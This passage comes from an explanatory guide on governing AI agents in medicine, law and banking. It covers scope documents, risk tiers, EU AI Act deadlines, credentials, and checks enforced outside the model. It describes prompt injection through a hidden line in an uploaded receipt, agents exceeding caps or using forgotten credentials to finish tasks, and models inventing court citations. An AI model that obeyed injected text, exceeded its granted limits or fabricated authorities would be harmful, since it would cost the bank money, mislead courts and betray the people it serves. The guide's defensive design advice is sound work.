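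Nolla's agent would probably fail the first condition, because it analyses photographs of the skin to assess a disease. Doctronic's agent seems closer to qualifying for the exemption while a doctor reviews each renewal and can see the reasons for it. Once the agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, no professional is weighing its advice, and the case for exemption becomes much weaker. Removing the doctor's review can therefore change the software's legal status even if its code stays the same.

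Software outside the exemption doesn't always need FDA clearance before sale. The agency exempts many low-risk devices from that review and chooses not to enforce its requirements for some others. Legal researchers have asked whether Doctronic's system should go through premarket review, and Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority. A company with a state agreement still has to determine whether its software needs FDA review.

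A maker that significantly updates a device may need to make a new FDA submission. Makers of AI devices can avoid some of these submissions through a predetermined change control plan, under final guidance that the FDA issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

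Suppose an acne agent were an authorised device with such a plan. Its maker might retrain the image model on more photographs of dark skin and release the new version only if it passed a test fixed in advance. Extending the agent to antibiotic pills would probably fall outside the plan, because it would change what the device is for. The maker would find it harder to plan for a supplier replacing the underlying language model, since it may not know beforehand what will change. A clinic that buys an agent should ask which updates the plan covers and how it will find out when one is made.

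### What a lawyer must do before relying on an agent

A lawyer generally does not need a waiver to have an agent draft a claim if she takes responsibility for the draft. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to their use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules, but these mostly follow the association's model rules.

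Under the duty of competence, a lawyer must understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and check its work as closely as the task demands. Under the duty of supervision, managers must set policies, train staff, and make sure that anyone using the tool follows the profession's rules. Under the duty of candour, a lawyer must not make a false statement of law or fact to a court, and must correct any she has already made. She must also keep clients' information confidential, which affects what an agent may read and where it may send what it reads.

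Lawyers who use AI have had the most visible trouble with the duty of candour, because language models can invent court decisions with convincing names and quotations. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

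American courts have imposed a range of penalties:

- In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She doubted that fines were enough of a deterrent.
- In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were invented.
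- In February 2026 a federal appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and indicated that she would probably have faced a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI. In November 2025 it held just over 500 cases, and he was finding two or three new ones a day, which would take the total past 1,000 within a year. The database includes cases where people represented themselves, so it doesn't count only lawyers' failures. It also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

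Most of these cases involved a person who pasted text from a chatbot into a document and then signed it. An agent with access to a court's electronic filing system could file such a document without anyone opening it. The lawyer's duties would not be reduced, but she would lose the chance to catch mistakes before filing. A firm can prevent this by not giving the agent the filing tool, or by requiring a named lawyer's approval before the agent files.

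### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law (trading as Garfield AI), a firm built around an AI system. The SRA described it as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

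The system can write to a debtor to ask for payment, prepare a formal letter before a claim, draft the claim and guide the client as far as a trial. It cannot propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models. This restriction prevents it from citing invented cases, an error that has embarrassed many other lawyers. The restriction is also practical for small debt claims, since most depend on an invoice, a contract and whether the debtor paid.

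The client has to approve each step before the system takes it. She can catch factual errors, because she knows whether the debtor owes £3,000 or has already paid half. Her approval is less useful for catching legal errors, since a business owner who cannot tell whether the letter gives the debtor long enough to reply will probably approve it anyway. The firm's solicitors therefore cannot rely on her approval in place of their own supervision.

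Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same compulsory insurance as other SRA-regulated firms. The SRA also looked at how the firm would check quality, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The authorisation belongs to the firm, not the software, so another company could not gain permission to practise by buying a copy of the system.

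### Who can stop the agent, and what earns it more freedom

In Utah, several people can interrupt a prescription renewal. The patient can ask for a doctor, the pharmacist can send the case back, and the company's physicians can overrule the agent. The state can also end the pilot. The pharmacist is especially useful as a check because she works outside the company and sees the prescription before the patient takes anything.

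Fewer outsiders can stop a legal agent early. At Garfield AI the client can refuse a step and the solicitors can intervene, but the opponent and the judge usually see a document only after it has been sent. They may be better than a pharmacist at finding faults, since the opponent has a strong incentive to look for them. But by then the client may have lost time or money, and a debtor without a lawyer may not check the document at all. The SRA can restrict the firm or withdraw its authorisation, which protects future clients more than the present one.

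The professions differ more in the proof they require. Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement, and the public can hold both the company and the state to that figure. The SRA has published no equivalent for Garfield AI. Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, said at its launch that he was checking every output and planned to move to checking samples. The solicitors who answer for the system are therefore mainly the ones who decide when it is good enough to make that change. They have a strong incentive to be careful, but checking fewer documents also saves them money.

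A single pass mark would suit legal work badly if it treated a misspelt street name and a missed deadline as equal errors. A law firm could still set its own test before reducing checks. It might require 300 consecutive claims without a wrong defendant, amount or deadline, have a solicitor outside the project mark them, and return to full checking after the first serious mistake. If a client later complained, the firm could show why it had stopped reading every document.

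## Setting the agent's purpose, permitted actions and risk tier

Once a firm knows its duties, it can decide what its agent may do. It records the decision in a scope document, which engineers later turn into limits on the agent and auditors use as a standard. The firm also assigns the agent a risk tier, so that one that could cause serious harm gets stronger controls than one that could only waste a colleague's time.

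### Writing the scope

The person who will own the agent first defines its purpose, which has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. "Help customers with card problems" is too broad because it would cover almost any action. A narrower purpose would be "Settle disputes in which a shop charged twice, charged the wrong amount or failed to deliver". A £30 payment to calm an angry customer would then be out of scope, even though the invented bank's refund tool would allow it.

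Next, she sits with the staff who settle disputes and follows a few dozen past cases from start to finish. She lists every action and piece of information those cases needed, and nothing else. The agent may not do anything that isn't on the list. Writing down the most tempting forbidden actions still helps, because an engineer who wants to add a tool a year later can see that the bank considered and rejected it.

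She then specifies the amounts, the customers the agent may serve and the conditions in which it may run. The scope also needs an end date and a named owner. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports similar advice from Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, who urges banks to document what their AI tools may do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down.

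For the invented bank's agent, the scope might read:

| Part | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle disputes in which a shop charged twice, charged the wrong amount or failed to deliver |
| Permitted actions | Read the dispute and its attachments, search the customer's card payments, ask her for evidence up to twice, make a refund, pass the case to staff |
| Forbidden actions | Reject a dispute, decide a case of suspected fraud, change a customer's details, offer credit or a goodwill payment |
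| Data | Twelve months of payments on the disputed card, and a marker for customers whom staff should serve, without the reason |
| Amounts | £200 per dispute, £400 per customer in 90 days, £20,000 a day in total |
| Customers | Adults with a personal account in the UK who write to the bank themselves |
| Operating conditions | The ledger and fraud checks are working, staff are on duty to take cases, and the model is the version the bank tested |
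| Duration | Six months, after which the agent stops unless the bank renews its approval |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name, who can narrow the scope or suspend the agent at once but needs the risk committee's approval to widen it |

The £200 limit caps a single mistake, and the £400 limit stops a customer from splitting one large claim into several small ones. The daily total protects the bank from an error that the agent repeats. It cuts the agent's maximum payout in a 30-day month from £2 million to £600,000. If a large shop's collapse brought in £540,000 of claims within a week, the agent could pay at most £140,000, and staff would have to decide the rest. Customers with ordinary disputes would also wait longer that week, so the owner would need to find extra staff.

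The approval expires because the agent's surroundings change even if the bank doesn't change the software. Fraudsters learn new methods, and shops change how they describe payments on a statement. Suppliers also replace their models often. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. An expiry date makes someone review the scope even if nobody has noticed a change.

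### Why office work is harder to delimit than roads

Engineers who build automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system may run. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, includes limits on geography, time of day, weather and type of road among these conditions. For example, when Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021, the car could drive itself only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h.

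The idea works well for the "operating conditions" row of the bank's scope. Software can check whether the ledger is working and which model version is running, much as a car can check its speed. Vehicle engineers also plan what a car should do when it leaves its domain, such as hand control to the driver or come to a safe stop. An agent needs the same kind of plan. If the ledger fails after the agent requests a refund but before it records it, simply stopping could leave the customer unpaid or let a clerk pay her twice. The bank should have the agent mark the case as unfinished and send it to someone who can check whether the money moved.

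The customer's circumstances are much harder to check. Suppose a woman disputes an £80 taxi fare that her partner put on her card without asking. It looks like an ordinary dispute on the record, but it may be part of a pattern of financial abuse, and a routine reply to a shared email address could put her at risk. No sensor detects such abuse, so the agent has to infer it from what she writes, and she may have good reason to leave it out.

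People also adapt to the agent's limits. A fraudster who learns that the agent pays claims for missing goods up to £200 can claim £190 for a parcel they falsely say never arrived. The bank therefore can't treat a case as safe just because it fits the written conditions. It can make the conditions as measurable as possible, tell the agent to hand over anything unfamiliar, and use later checks to find cases that only appeared to fit.

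### Setting the tier

The OCC suggests to its examiners that a bank's controls could become stronger as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Its framework ends with an example method and example tier definitions, which a bank can adapt or replace with its own. State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. Their umbrella group published its own risk tiers for examiners in September 2026, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

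The OCC's three main factors are consequences, agency and human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors from the framework, including reversibility, financial impact, data sensitivity, how explainable the results are, and which other systems depend on the agent. A bank is safer starting with the worst plausible outcome and letting the other factors raise the tier than adding up a score for each factor. In a sum, a low score for data sensitivity would offset a high score for irreversible harm.

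The invented bank might use three tiers:

| Tier | Worst plausible outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff lose time or correct a document | The owner approves the use and checks samples |
| Middle | Customers or the bank lose money, and the bank can put customers right and absorb its own loss | An independent team tests the agent, software enforces its limits, and staff check samples every week |
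| High | A customer suffers harm that money can't easily repair, or losses threaten the bank | A person decides each case, and the risk committee approves the use |

The dispute agent fits the middle tier because it has a limit on its daily total. Without that limit, a small bank might have to put it in the high tier, since a repeated error could threaten the bank. The owner may therefore have to tighten the scope and recheck the tier several times until the agent fits a tier whose controls the bank can afford. An agent with several tools takes the tier of its most dangerous one, even if it rarely uses that tool, so the owner has good reason to remove a tool the agent hardly needs.

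### What autonomy scales add

Mills wrote his review for the FCA's board. He arranges uses of AI by what the person does:

1. As an operator, she uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a product's terms.
2. As a collaborator, she plans and acts together with it, perhaps comparing savings products.
3. As a consultant, she guides an AI that leads the work, such as one that builds a plan for switching accounts.
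4. As an approver, she signs off key steps, such as a transfer the AI has prepared.
5. As an observer, she monitors an AI that acts within limits agreed beforehand.

Safin and Balta use the same five roles for autonomy. Both works take them from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent support for the scale. Safin and Balta add a separate five-level scale for agency. At level 1, the agent works only on supplied text. At level 2 it uses safe internal tools, at level 3 it reads outside sources, at level 4 it makes changes that are easy to undo, and at level 5 it makes changes that are hard to undo.

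Three uses show what the extra scale adds. The first, from Safin and Balta, is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The second is the dispute agent when it refunds up to £200. The third is an assistant that reads a loan applicant's file and recommends an answer to a loan officer, who decides. The second and third uses are invented, and their placements are based on each scale's definitions.

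| Use | Mills's role for the person | Autonomy (Safin and Balta) | Agency (Safin and Balta) | Invented bank's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation monitor | Observer | 5 | 3 | Low |
| Dispute agent | Observer | 5 | 5 | Middle |
| Loan assistant | Consultant | 3 | 1 | High |

Mills's scale puts the legislation monitor and the dispute agent at the same level, although only the dispute agent can move money. The agency scale separates them. Both scales put the loan assistant at the bottom, even though it could do the most harm to a customer. If it misreads a customer's income and the officer follows its advice, she may lose the house she was about to buy. Neither scale measures how much a decision matters to the person affected. The agency scale also gives a £5 payment and a £500,000 payment the same level.

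The OCC's three factors can also support different tiers for the loan assistant. Its consequences are serious, but it has little agency and a person decides. Giving most weight to that oversight and choosing the middle tier would be a mistake unless a bank had evidence that its loan officers catch errors. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack information or trust the output too readily. The invented bank therefore sets the tier as if the officer would accept every recommendation, and reconsiders once it has measured how many errors she finds.

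The autonomy scales are more useful for choosing controls within a tier. Mills expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to use stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome. Safin and Balta argue that higher autonomy leaves people less opportunity to correct mistakes, so an agent with more autonomy should have less agency. They sketch this trade-off without a formula and support it with two worked examples from the public sector. It is a sensible design rule, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate a safe refund limit.

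### When EU law classes a use as high-risk

The EU's AI Act would single out the loan assistant. The Act also applies to a firm outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU, so the hypothetical bank would have to consider it if the bank took on customers in Ireland.

A use can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including credit. The list covers systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but not those used to detect financial fraud. AI can also be high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. Some medical software falls into this group.

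A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as the loan assistant does. The dispute agent is probably not on the list, since it decides whether a shop owes a refund, not whether a customer deserves credit. Neither is software that drafts a debt claim for a business, because the entry on justice concerns AI used by courts or on their behalf. The Act classifies systems by the kind of decision involved, so a tool that only gives advice can be high-risk when an agent that pays out money is not.

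A deployer of a high-risk system has several duties, most of them in Article 26 of the Act. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend it if it presents a risk
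- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them

A lender must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses a system to judge creditworthiness.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the date for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both new dates. A bank that signs a three-year contract for a loan assistant in December 2026 will still be using it when the duties begin, so it would do well to ask now for the instructions and logs it will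 need.

The postponement leaves other parts of the Act in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus added new categories of prohibited AI. Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules kept their original date of 2 August 2026. An Irish customer who writes to the dispute agent should therefore be able to tell that she is dealing with AI.

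According to the same article, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use. Suppose the bank let its dispute agent score customers by how often they claim, and used the scores to set their credit limits. The agent, previously outside the high-risk class, would move into it, and the bank would take on the provider's heavier duties. The "purpose" row of the scope protects the bank from doing this by accident.

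### Limiting risk before launch in Singapore

IMDA's voluntary framework for agentic AI in Singapore begins with what a firm should settle before deployment. The firm first asks whether the task suits an agent. It considers how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on how well the field tolerates errors, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also considers how likely a mistake is, since mistakes are more likely when the agent has more autonomy or the task is more complex.

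It helps to assess the likelihood of an error separately from the size of the loss. The dispute agent could lose the bank £200 on either a double charge or a claim about faulty furniture, but it is more likely to misjudge the furniture claim because it has to weigh photographs and two conflicting accounts. The bank could let the agent settle double charges and leave claims about faulty goods to staff, without changing the amount.

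IMDA then tells firms to limit what the agent can do. They should give it only the tools and data its task requires, set fixed procedures for steps that need no discretion, and have a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department accountable for it, and an agent acting for an employee should not have wider permissions than that employee. For the invented bank, this means a junior clerk who may refund £100 can't use the agent to refund £200 on her behalf. The framework leaves the limits to each firm, which suits a document for every industry but gives a bank little help in choosing between a refund limit of £200 and one of £500.

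### Whether a narrow scope leaves enough value

Safin and Balta accept that a firm can limit an agent so tightly that it is hardly worth having. In their least useful configuration, a person supplies a document, waits for a summary and copies it into another system herself, so the agent can do little harm but also saves little work.

An agent with a limited scope can still save a lot of work. If the invented bank's agent settles 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly disputes, and each would have taken a clerk 15 minutes, it saves 1,500 hours a month. Sheldon Mills reports that more than half of the financial firms in recent industry research were piloting or deploying agents, mostly with limited scope and human oversight. Firms evidently expect some benefit from limited agents, although running a pilot doesn't prove that they got it.

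For the other 4,000 disputes, the bank could let the agent collect the evidence and prepare a refund that a clerk can release or cancel. In Safin and Balta's terms, this lowers its agency from level 5 to level 4. If this cut the clerk's work from 15 minutes to five per dispute, it would save about another 670 hours without letting the agent pay out any more money by itself.

The usual reply to the objection is that the bank can start with a narrow scope and widen it as evidence accumulates, as Utah's prescribing pilots reduce doctors' review in stages. Suppose 1,000 of the remaining disputes each month are for between £200 and £500, with an average of £320. If the agent could settle them alone, the bank would save a further five minutes on each, or about 83 hours a month, worth roughly £2,080 at £25 an hour. Seven extra wrong refunds a month would cost £2,240, which is more than the saving.

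The bank can get evidence on this with little extra work, because staff already decide these cases. During a trial, the agent records what it would have done, and the clerk decides without seeing the agent's answer. About 460 correct answers in a row would give the bank 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.65 per cent, the point at which the extra refunds stop paying for themselves. At 1,000 cases a month, reaching that number would take about two weeks.

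Even after a good trial, the bank would have other risks to weigh before raising the limit. Paying these disputes would add about £10,700 a day to the agent's refunds. If the agent already paid £12,000 on a normal day, the bank would also have to raise the £20,000 daily total and accept a larger loss on a bad day. Fraudsters would also have a reason to submit £490 claims, which they would not have sent during the trial. The bank could raise the limit to £300 first and watch for a cluster of claims just below it. Waiting for evidence works less well for rare but severe harms. Even 460 cases without a mistake are very weak evidence about one that happens once in 10,000 cases, so the bank should keep a person deciding any case where a single such mistake would be intolerable.

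## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The invented bank's scope document caps a refund at £200 but cannot itself block a larger one. The quickest way to apply the cap is to write it into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each case.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

A model has to interpret its instructions and may misread them. A model told to refund no more than £200 per dispute might treat a complaint about two £150 charges as two disputes and refund £300. It may also weigh the limit against its task. If the prompt asks it to settle disputes quickly, it might approve a £210 claim from a customer who has waited a month because the amount is close to the limit.

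Text the model reads can also mislead it. The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's uploaded receipt as one stream of words, and someone could hide a line in the receipt that gives the limit for this shop as £2,000. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Better models make these mistakes less often, but a limit has to hold every time. A model that kept to the cap in 99.9 per cent of the 1,000 monthly disputes between £200 and £500 would still exceed it by accident about once a month. A fraudster could also keep submitting claims until he found wording that made the model exceed the cap.

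An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends keeping such limits in a settings file and having ordinary software check each request against them, since persuasive wording has no effect on that software. The prompt should still mention the limit so that the agent wastes less time proposing refunds that the bank will refuse.

### One refund, step by step

In O'Reilly's design, the agent may look things up freely, but it can change something only by submitting a request to a separate program that contains no language model. Suppose a shop has charged a customer £64 twice. The agent finds both payments, decides to refund one, and fills in a request with fixed fields for the action, dispute, payment, amount and reason. The program then decides what happens next. The agent also writes an explanation for staff, which the program ignores so that persuasive wording cannot trigger a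 payment.

The program makes these checks:

| Check | What the program confirms | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request carries the dispute agent's own valid credential | Refuse and alert staff |
| Permission | The scope allows this action for this customer | Refuse |
| Required fields | The request names a dispute, a payment, an amount and a reason | Return it and name the missing field |
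| Payment record | The payment is hers, nobody has refunded it, and the refund is no larger than the payment | Refuse |
| Amount | The refund fits the limits of £200 per dispute, £400 per customer in 90 days and £20,000 a day | Pass it to a person |

The program pays the £64 refund and holds a £450 refund for a clerk. It refuses a request to offer the customer an overdraft, because the bank never approved the agent to arrange credit. The program routes cases to a person, but the bank decides separately how to choose those cases.

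The program should take its facts from the bank's own systems wherever it can. If the agent supplied the account number, one wrong digit could send the money to a stranger. The dispute record already identifies the customer, because she logged in to open it.

The program has to reserve the money for each refund as it checks the limit. Otherwise, if the agent has paid out £19,950 today and submits two £40 refunds at the same moment, both could pass the check against the £20,000 limit and take the total to £20,030. O'Reilly's design also repeats the checks just before an action runs, even if a person has approved it. If the shop refunds the £450 itself while the case waits in the queue, the clerk's approval should not trigger a second payment.

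All this adds delay and gives the bank another set of rules to maintain. The O'Reilly article acknowledges that this design is often excessive for a low-risk assistant.

### A small test of typed action contracts

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. Its system uses "typed action contracts", each of which defines one action: the fields it needs, the kind of value each field accepts, who may take the action, the rules it must satisfy and the code that carries it out. The system gives the model only the actions that the current user may take. If a user asks to change John's phone number and there are three Johns, the system prompts the user to specify which one.

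The system was tested on a staging copy of a business application for managing clients, using 25 tasks of seven kinds, many of them designed to provoke errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, attempted each task once with all the controls on, then once with three of them off: the permission filter, request validation and the step in which a person confirms an action.

| Result | Controls on | Controls off |
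|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

In one of the two unsafe changes, the model added a note to the wrong client's record, and in the other it entered incorrect data for a client it had misidentified. The application's access rules blocked three actions that the user had no permission to take, but they could not block these two because the user was allowed to edit both clients and the requests were correctly formed.

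The agent finished more tasks with limits than without them, partly because the checks produced useful error messages. When a user asked for a new client record for Acme, the validation step reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model asked for them. With the controls off, the model got only a general failure message and guessed at values until the third attempt worked. The bank's program should be as specific as the validation step when it returns a request.

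Human help accounts for much of the difference, though. Five of the six extra completed tasks involved an ambiguous client or several linked steps, where the full system asks the user to choose or approve. The test therefore compares a system that has both software checks and human help with one that has neither. Sohail and Haider did not switch off the controls one at a time, so the test cannot show what the software would achieve alone.

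The test is also small. If the two set-ups were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Seeing no unsafe changes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 11 per cent. Sohail and Haider built the system and designed the tasks. During the evaluation, they also corrected a faulty contract that had caused five validation failures in a row. Nobody performed the tasks by hand, so the reported 13-fold speed-up over manual work relies on industry timings.

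The completion rates are too uncertain to apply to a bank. The two changes to the wrong client's record are more useful, because even one proves that a valid request from an authorised user can still change the wrong record.

### Giving the agent its own credential

The identity check depends on a credential, such as a password or cryptographic key, which software presents to prove who or what is making a request. The easy option is to lend the agent a clerk's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. If the bank in the example did this, its records would show the agent's refunds as the clerk's, and it could not lock out the agent without locking her out too.

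Like IMDA, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to its operator, and only the permissions its task requires (least privilege).

The credential should also expire. Developers often give agents long-lived keys and leave them readable in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. The bank could instead issue a token, a short-lived digital pass, for each dispute. It might last ten minutes and work only with the refund service. Standards such as OAuth 2.0 already support such tokens. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a secret key held by the agent's software, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

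The bank must be able to revoke the credential before it expires. If a system misses the revocation notice, a ten-minute expiry limits how long the agent can keep using the credential there.

Finally, a request should include proof of whose authority the agent is using. The token can name the dispute agent and the approval it acts under, which came from the head of card disputes. Providing this proof is harder when one agent hands work to another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) includes such chains of delegation among its main use cases for agent authorisation. If the dispute agent asked a second agent to read a receipt, the second agent should get access to that receipt only and no power to make refunds. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which is meant to carry information about the agent's authority along the chain and narrow that authority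 at each step.

### Why access systems built for staff fit agents badly

Banks already have systems for granting and reviewing access, but designed them for employees. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report deploying agents to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The access system could not grant permissions for a single agent's task, and by default the agents got production service accounts (logins for software) with far more access than any one task required.

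The problem came to light in an access review, in which a firm checks that each account's permissions match somebody's job. The reviewers found permissions that no role justified. No agent had misused them, but Guda and colleagues argue that a clean history is not enough, because a regulated firm has to show an auditor that the agent *could not* have exceeded its mandate.

Guda and colleagues turned the layer through which agents call tools into a checkpoint. It checks each request against what the agent may do in that workflow and records the request. Narrower access can also help a firm process more applications when an outside service limits queries. If a credit bureau accepts 1,000 queries an hour and each application needs two, the firm can process at most 500 applications an hour, and fewer if agents make needless queries. Guda and colleagues derived this benefit from a formula and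 did not measure it.

The study covers one deployment, and its operational records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much excess access the agents had. But other practitioners have made similar complaints. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) criticises access systems that assume long-lived human accounts, and NIST notes that overly broad, role-based permissions were a problem well before agents.

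### American standards for agent identity are unfinished

The US does not yet have a finished standard for agent identity that a bank could require a supplier to meet. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre proposes to build a demonstration with commercially available products and publish a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*).

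NIST has since published its August post and, in October, a second post, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had not yet drafted a project description.

Work on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting them from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. It is for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but a bank could apply much of it to its own agents now.

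Customers' agents are harder to identify, because a customer who shares her password lets her agent log in as her. The UK has no definition of agent identity and no standard framework for delegating authority to an agent, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of Sheldon Mills's review.

### The fault in the dispute agent's credential

The invented bank gives its agent a separate credential, but an engineer saves time by copying the dispute clerks' permissions to it. Clerks sometimes close accounts that thieves have taken over, so the agent's credential allows account closure too. The agent's scope does not include closing accounts, but the bank's account system would accept the request.

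The checking program does not help, because the engineers use it only for refunds. They thought the agent's other tools were harmless and connected them directly to the bank's systems. One of these tools updates a case by sending a record number and a new status. If the agent tried to close a dispute but sent the account number by mistake, the account system would accept the agent's valid credential, which has permission to close accounts, and close the customer's account.

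Nobody notices before launch that the agent's credential lets it close accounts, because the bank's tests follow the agent through ordinary disputes, which never require closing one. A reviewer could have found the fault in an afternoon by checking each of the credential's permissions against the agent's scope, and could then have tested it by trying to close a dummy account with that credential. To fix it, the bank has to remove the permission and send every tool that changes a record through the checking program.

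### Spending caps, rate limits and stop controls

An agent with a correct credential can still repeat a permitted mistake. The bank's £20,000 daily cap limits the loss, but a faulty agent could spend it on 100 refunds of £200 within minutes. A rate limit gives staff time to react. The agent normally makes about 25 refunds an hour over an eight-hour day. With a limit of 40 an hour, it could pay out at most £8,000 in the first hour and would need at least two hours to reach the daily cap.

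The bank should keep these counts in one place. If it ran two copies of the agent and each kept its own count, the real daily cap would be £40,000.

Rate limits need to fit the agent's workload. In one of O'Reilly's examples, the system suspends an agent that asks for human help more than three times an hour. The dispute agent passes about 17 cases an hour to staff, so that limit would suspend it within 15 minutes on a normal morning.

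The bank can also make its refunds easier to reverse by holding each one for two hours. If a team leader notices a fault within that time, she can cancel the payments it caused. The delay matters little in most disputes but could hurt someone who needs the money for food that day. For other actions, the bank can give the agent a more limited tool, such as one that marks a file for deletion and leaves staff to delete it.

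A stop control has to block the agent's actions from outside the model, because telling the model to stop only adds another instruction to the prompt. Ceasing to issue tokens isn't enough either. At a steady 40 refunds an hour, the agent could make about seven more before a ten-minute token expired. The checking program should therefore refuse all new requests as soon as someone uses the control. It should also freeze the refunds on hold and pass unfinished cases to staff.

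The team leader on duty should be able to pause the agent without calling the software company or finding a senior manager. Restarting it can require the owner's approval, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart. The bank should practise pausing the agent during working hours and measure how long it takes for the last payment to stop.

### What these checks cannot catch

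The checking program can limit only the actions that pass through it. If an engineer writes a script to clear a backlog and connects it directly to the payment system, none of the limits apply. Guda and colleagues consider this kind of bypass the main practical threat to their design. NIST also warns that an agent trying to finish its task may find a forgotten credential and use it. The bank can block the most dangerous bypass by having the payment system reject any agent refund that does not come from the checking program.

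The program can also enforce the wrong rule. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new policy still needed sign-off before the agents could use it. The agents kept applying the old policy, and internal audit found the error. Similarly, if the head of card disputes lowered the refund limit to £150 and nobody updated the program, every £180 refund would pass its checks despite being outside scope.

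A permitted refund made for the wrong reason is the hardest to catch. If the agent believes a false £190 claim for a missing parcel, the program pays because the credential is valid, the request is complete and the amount is within the limit. Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their system can determine from a case's records whether the agent followed their control rules. They state that the proof does not cover a permitted action taken for an improper purpose, and that a complete record may describe a wrong decision.

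The bank can check some refund reasons against its own data. If the agent gives "charged twice" as the reason, the program can require two payments of the same amount to the same shop within a few days. This would stop many mistaken refunds, although a customer who had bought two £64 train tickets would still pass the check. The bank's ledger can't show whether a parcel arrived. The bank could set a lower limit for missing-parcel claims or ask the shop for proof of delivery, but someone may still have to decide whether to believe the customer or the shop.

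## Deciding when the agent must hand a case to a person

Software checks can't settle a doubtful £190 parcel claim, so the bank has to decide in advance when the agent must stop and hand the case to a person. The trigger can be a fixed rule, the agent's uncertainty about the answer, or a request outside the agent's scope.

### Which trigger suits which risk

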